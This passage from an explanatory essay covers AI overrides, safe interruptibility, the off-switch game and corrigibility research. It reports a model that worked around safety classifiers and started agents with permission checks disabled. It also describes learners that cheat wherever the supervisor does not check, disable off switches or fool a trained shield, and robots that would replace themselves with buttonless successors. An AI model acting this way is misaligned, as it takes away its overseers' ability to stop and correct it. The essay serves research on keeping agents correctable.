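Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It blocks about 500 harmless requests, so roughly five out of six blocks are mistakes. That may be acceptable if the user gets a good answer from another model a moment later. But frequent mistakes may lead people to use the system less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes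 requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Pilots and engineers may likewise switch off a system that interrupts them too often.

### Lessons for general agents

Designers of an override for any agent should treat the override itself as a possible hazard and ask what happens if it acts wrongly several times in a row. A safeguard that restores a server's last backup whenever it detects damage could erase a day's work on a false alarm, then erase the repairs if it misfires again. Limiting repeated activations, as the redesigned MCAS does, would be useful here too.

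Independent evidence also helps in any setting. MCAS now checks two sensors, and Anthropic found that its probe and its larger classifier each catch cases that the other misses. The benefit is smaller if both sources make the same mistake.

The Tempe crash shows the risk of relying on a person who has little to do until something goes wrong. People supervising a software agent face a similar problem if they must approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. An alarm helps only if it gives them enough time to understand the situation and act. The Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands, and an agent with several safeguards needs such a rule.

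Auto GCAS can wait until the last safe moment to act because its task is narrow. Engineers know how tightly an F-16 can pull up, so they can calculate that moment, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. No such calculation exists for an agent that answers emails or edits a company's records. An override for such an agent has to act early, on weaker evidence, so it will cause more false alarms than one that can wait.

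Handing over to another model also works better in a conversation than in a long task. A weaker model can give a student a good biology answer, but it may be unable to finish a complicated database migration that a stronger one has started. Anthropic notes that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block that the user did nothing to cause. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 must set up the handover themselves. Until they do, a blocked request stops, and an unattended agent could halt halfway through its work.

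The most important difference, raised in the previous section, is that an agent that writes code may be able to get around its override. An F-16 pilot can cancel Auto GCAS only in the ways its designers provided, and the woman in Tempe had no influence on Uber's software. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it also started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. At a million outputs a day, a rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases, and an agent that has bypassed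 a check can do damage without having a hostile goal.

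## What changes when the overridden agent learns

The proof behind Simplex holds for any untrusted controller, as long as the override assesses the situation correctly and the controller can't bypass it. Both conditions are harder to meet when the controller learns, because overrides affect how well its actions turn out, and it learns from those results.

An agent can learn to avoid an override, provoke it or rely on it. If people stop a delivery robot whenever it cuts through a kitchen, it may learn to go through when nobody is watching. If the person who stops it also carries it to its charger, it may enter the kitchen in order to be stopped. It may also stop looking out for people, because someone always halts it in time. An agent that plans can arrive at the same behaviour without trial and error if its world model includes the override. The problem is practical as well as theoretical,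 since AI agents exceeded their permitted scope in several tests in 2026.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions make outdoor work look less rewarding than it is, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

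Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in the world. If π is the policy the agent has learned and π_INT is the one the operator imposes, such as standing still, the agent follows

θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π

Here I is 1 when the operator presses the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that a press takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if, for any interruptions, its designer can raise θ towards 1 over time while π still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. The strict version requires the difference in value between the two policies to shrink to zero in the situations the interrupted agent reaches.

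The definition of safe interruptibility requires the agent to be wrong about its future. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the policy that earns the most reward under interruptions is not always safely interruptible. In their example, one course of action is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if interruptions happen more than half the time, and another is always worth 1.8. An agent that correctly predicts the interruptions takes the second course and so avoids them.

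### One update under two rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of learning from reward. Both store an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. Each time the agent moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward r, the method shifts the estimate part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning's target is r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in s′).
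- Sarsa's target is r + γ × (the estimate for the action the agent actually takes in s′).

The discount γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot's estimates are 8 for going outside and 6 for staying in to sort boxes. Once it is outside, its estimates are 10 for carrying a box and 0 for standing still. Each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The robot goes outside, which brings no immediate reward, and the operator immediately makes it stand still.

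| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| New estimate for going outside | (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 | (8 + 0)/2 = 4 |
| Preferred action next time | Go outside | Stay in |

Q-learning updates its estimate using the best available action, so the forced stop has no effect on it. Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken, so interruptions affect its estimate. If the operator stops half of all outings and the other estimates stay the same, Q-learning's estimate approaches 9, while Sarsa's varies around 4.5, which is too low for the robot to choose to go outside. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, which updates the estimate using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has forced a different one.

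### What the proof assumes

The result for Q-learning holds only in the limit of endless learning. It requires that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that rewards are bounded. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often while its random exploration gradually fades, and the size of its updates must shrink at a suitable rate.

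Frequent interruptions could prevent this exploration, so θ has to start below 1. One schedule the proof allows is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps. A smaller c reduces that share but leaves less room for exploration. An emergency stop that sometimes does nothing by design would be unacceptable on a dangerous machine.

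The result requires every state to be reachable, so it excludes irreversible accidents and covers repeated, temporary interruptions, not switching an agent off for good. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has given the agent a correct reward function. If people interrupt a safely interruptible agent because its reward is wrong, it learns nothing from the correction and will try the same thing again.

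They also prove a weaker version of the result, in which the average gap shrinks to zero, for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safe in this sense. Developers generally use such methods to train language models with reinforcement learning.

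### Which learners respond to an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to anything that changes an agent's actions, including shields and damaged motors. It compared four learners: Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa, a "virtual" Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those that earn the most reward.

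In one test environment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. It can complete the task honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while cheating earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

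Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds from earlier work. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might stop it on the way to its goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random.

| Learner | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | No | Yes |
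| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | Yes | No |

In the supervised task, each learner behaved the same way in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa acted as if the supervisor did not exist, and it caught them repeatedly. Ordinary Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in simulation. The evolution strategy earned the most by behaving well in the simulation, which the supervisor checked, and cheating in reality. A training method that rewarded whatever got past the check was enough to produce this behaviour, without a hostile motive or explicit planner.

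Langlois and Everitt prefer the two learners that kept getting caught, even though they earned less, because the overseer can see from their failures that the reward is faulty. But those learners got caught because they ignore changes to their actions, and they drank the whisky for the same reason. A robot that ignores such changes will also fail to protect its own motors.

The designer can partly choose what a learner ignores by choosing what to record. If the designer records that the robot stood still, Q-learning does not lower its estimate of the value of carrying boxes. That estimate falls if the designer instead records that the robot chose to carry a box and the environment stopped it, and Q-learning can then learn to avoid interruptions. Safe interruptibility therefore depends on the training data as well as the algorithm.

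### Relying on a shield

A shield can make reckless behaviour more rewarding than careful behaviour. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 3 for crossing a room carefully and 5 for crossing it at full speed, but full speed leads to a crash with a penalty of 100. A shield that brakes in time prevents the crash but adds a penalty of 1. With the shield on, the robot receives 4 for speeding and 3 for taking care, so a reward-maximising agent learns to speed. If the designer removes the shield after training, the robot still speeds and therefore crashes.

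An agent that ignores overrides can be just as unsafe without them, since it may never have learned to avoid the actions its shield replaced. Langlois and Everitt warn against policies that depend on interventions available only during training, such as a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road.

The experiments never switched the supervisor off. All four learners try to cheat when working in reality, so without the supervisor, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would probably start to succeed. Ordinary Sarsa would probably cheat less often at first, since it mostly stays in simulation. None of the four had learned to do the real task honestly, so a low number of successful violations under supervision is weak evidence of how an agent will behave alone. A direct test would compare the same trained policy with its shield on and off, in a simulator where crashes do no harm.

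Penalizing the agent whenever the shield intervenes can fix this. If each intervention takes another 2 from the speeding robot's reward, speeding is worth 2 and care becomes the better choice. However, the penalty also gives the agent a reason to evade detection by the shield. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the shield was itself a trained network, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled it. Penalties are therefore safer with a shield the agent cannot fool, such as a physical limit on speed.

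### The off-switch game

Q-learning tolerates interruptions because it doesn't take them into account. But an agent that plans may predict that a person could switch it off and that it then couldn't finish its task. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when such an agent would still leave its off switch enabled.

The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without asking the person, propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off.

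Suppose that the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by deferring, because the person stops it exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

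Now suppose that the person misjudges the action at rate e, whether it is good or bad. The robot gets 10 when the person correctly allows a good action and −10 when they wrongly allow a bad one:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If the person decides by flipping a coin, deferring is worth 1, and the robot does better by disabling the switch. The robot therefore has a reason to preserve the switch only if its use carries information, which it would not if lightning triggered it at random.

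If the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, where p is at least one half, the same calculation shows that deferring beats acting only when the person's error rate e is lower than 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring and will bypass anyone who might make a mistake.

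In some cases, it is reasonable for a robot to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, with a big red off switch within the child's reach. But a robot can be certain and wrong, and it would then have the same reasons to ignore its engineers as to ignore the toddler.

Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies doesn't solve this. In simulations, the extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. For the case where the human makes mistakes, the original analysis assumed a bell-shaped belief and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics of its beliefs.

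### Why an uncertain agent may still not defer

In the game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might value it but not expect to learn our actual preferences.

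Even a rational person may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with a program for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program suits version 1.0 (legacy code) or 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

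| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. The user's best rule is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The best joint policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this policy the assistant acts without asking half the time, even though it shares the user's goal completely.

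It would help if the assistant could tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always safely defer if it can pass on everything it observes. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the person and the agent exchange a limited amount, makes the agent defer less.

The most serious objection concerns mistakes in the robot's design. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe job worth 1 or a gamble worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which it is and tells the robot what to do. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it reads the −50 as +54. The faulty robot is properly uncertain whether the gamble is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than 1, so it takes the gamble whatever the person says. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and the gamble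 is bad, and the person loses 50. This lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up.

A stop button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the engineers wire the button so that the robot must obey, the person can ask for the safe job and press the button whenever a robot starts on the gamble. This yields 1 from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Carey's argument therefore supports relying on a small, separately verified override rather than on all of an agent's beliefs and goals being correct. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the button works, it will, and the loss returns.

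### Corrigibility and utility indifference

In 2015, Soares and colleagues named the wider problem corrigibility. A corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", according to a definition quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). As Carey restates their requirements, the system should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, and no incentive to prevent the press or to press the button itself. It should also build other agents only if they obey the button too.

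Corrigibility goes further than safe interruptibility. Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, defines interruptibility as safely changing an agent's policy and corrigibility as safely changing its values. A robot that lets an operator stop it for an hour could still resist being permanently given a different goal.

Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, is meant to remove the agent's motive to resist by compensating it. If the robot expects 54 from carrying on, it receives a credit of 54 for shutting down. The credit exists only in the robot's calculations. A fixed bonus would be simpler, but one large enough to make a faulty robot shut down would also make a working robot shut down instead of doing its job.

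Carey shows how the compensation can fail:

- If the credit matches what the robot expects when it reaches the button, a slightly better route that avoids the button is still attractive. A robot that could reuse the button's parts to earn 55 would do so.
- For the same reason, the robot has no motive to keep the button working in its successors. It might replace itself with a version that has no button.
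- If the designer adjusts the credit continually so that avoiding shutdown never pays, the robot becomes indifferent between its options, and its choice is undefined. Letting the person break every tie would mean that the person makes all the decisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed uncertainty as an alternative because it gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch. Carey's faulty robot shows that this reason can fail, and later work has not solved the problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends earlier results on shutdown resistance to agents that see only part of their surroundings. In its model, shutdown gives zero reward forever, some catastrophes earn a positive reward by mistake, and tampering with the reward gives more than twice the best ordinary reward. An agent that only maximises expected reward cannot be corrigible under these conditions.

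*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safety requires the latter two as well as uncertainty. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lesser good can make up for losing a greater one. If a robot valued its off switch above all savings in this sense, it would not dismantle the switch to reuse the parts, however much that saved. But it might neglect its work to guard the switch against unlikely dangers, and a designer would still have to specify what counts as a working switch.

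### Fixed circuits that steer a learning planner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, describes people as agents of this kind. In his account, most of the brain, including the cortex, starts with little built-in knowledge and learns a world model that it uses to plan. A smaller part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution fixed in advance. These circuits produce hunger, pain and fear, trigger reflexes such as flinching, and supply the rewards that the rest of the brain learns from.

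The fixed circuits can't interpret the planner's thoughts directly. The genome cannot specify a response to the thought of losing one's job, because no one is born with brain cells that stand for a job. Byrnes proposes that trained predictors take the planner's current thought as input and learn to predict what the fixed circuits will soon do, such as raise the heart rate or prepare the stomach for food. The fixed circuits respond to these predictions as well as to the senses.

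Suppose someone considers a short cut along a narrow ledge. The predictors have learned from earlier falls and near misses, so they forecast fear. The fixed circuits count this forecast against the plan, so the idea becomes unattractive and the person thinks of another route before taking a step. If the person does slip, the fixed circuits respond to the fall itself instead of the forecast, and the predictors learn from the difference.

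This kind of steering can influence plans that a reflex cannot. Allen's halt signal required an object directly ahead, while a predictor can respond to a danger that the planner has only imagined. The steering also shapes the planner's goals, so the planner has less reason to resist it than an agent has to resist an external veto. For AI, this suggests using a small, hand-written module to train and judge a planner that nobody fully understands.

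Its weak point is the predictors. They learn from experience, so their forecasts may be wrong for unfamiliar plans, much as MuZero's value estimates were unreliable for moves it had seldom tried. A planner may also describe a bad plan in a way that doesn't set off the alarm, as when a person thinks of a debt as "an investment". Because the planner's rewards depend on the forecasts, learning can favour such descriptions even if the planner has no intention to deceive.

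A capable planner can also change the signals that steer it. People understand enough about their own signals to take painkillers or drugs that suppress hunger. An AI agent with access to its own code could similarly alter its reward module, so the module would need protection from the agent, as an off switch does.

Byrnes's account is a theory about the brain, and parts of it are as uncertain as the arbiter in Daw's model. Even if it is right, nobody yet knows in detail which fixed circuits make people care about one another, so engineers can't simply copy them. Throughout history, people with much the same circuits have also ended up with very different goals. An engineer who built such an agent would need to test its predictors on plans unlike any in its training, and check whether the agent starts avoiding situations that set off their alarms.
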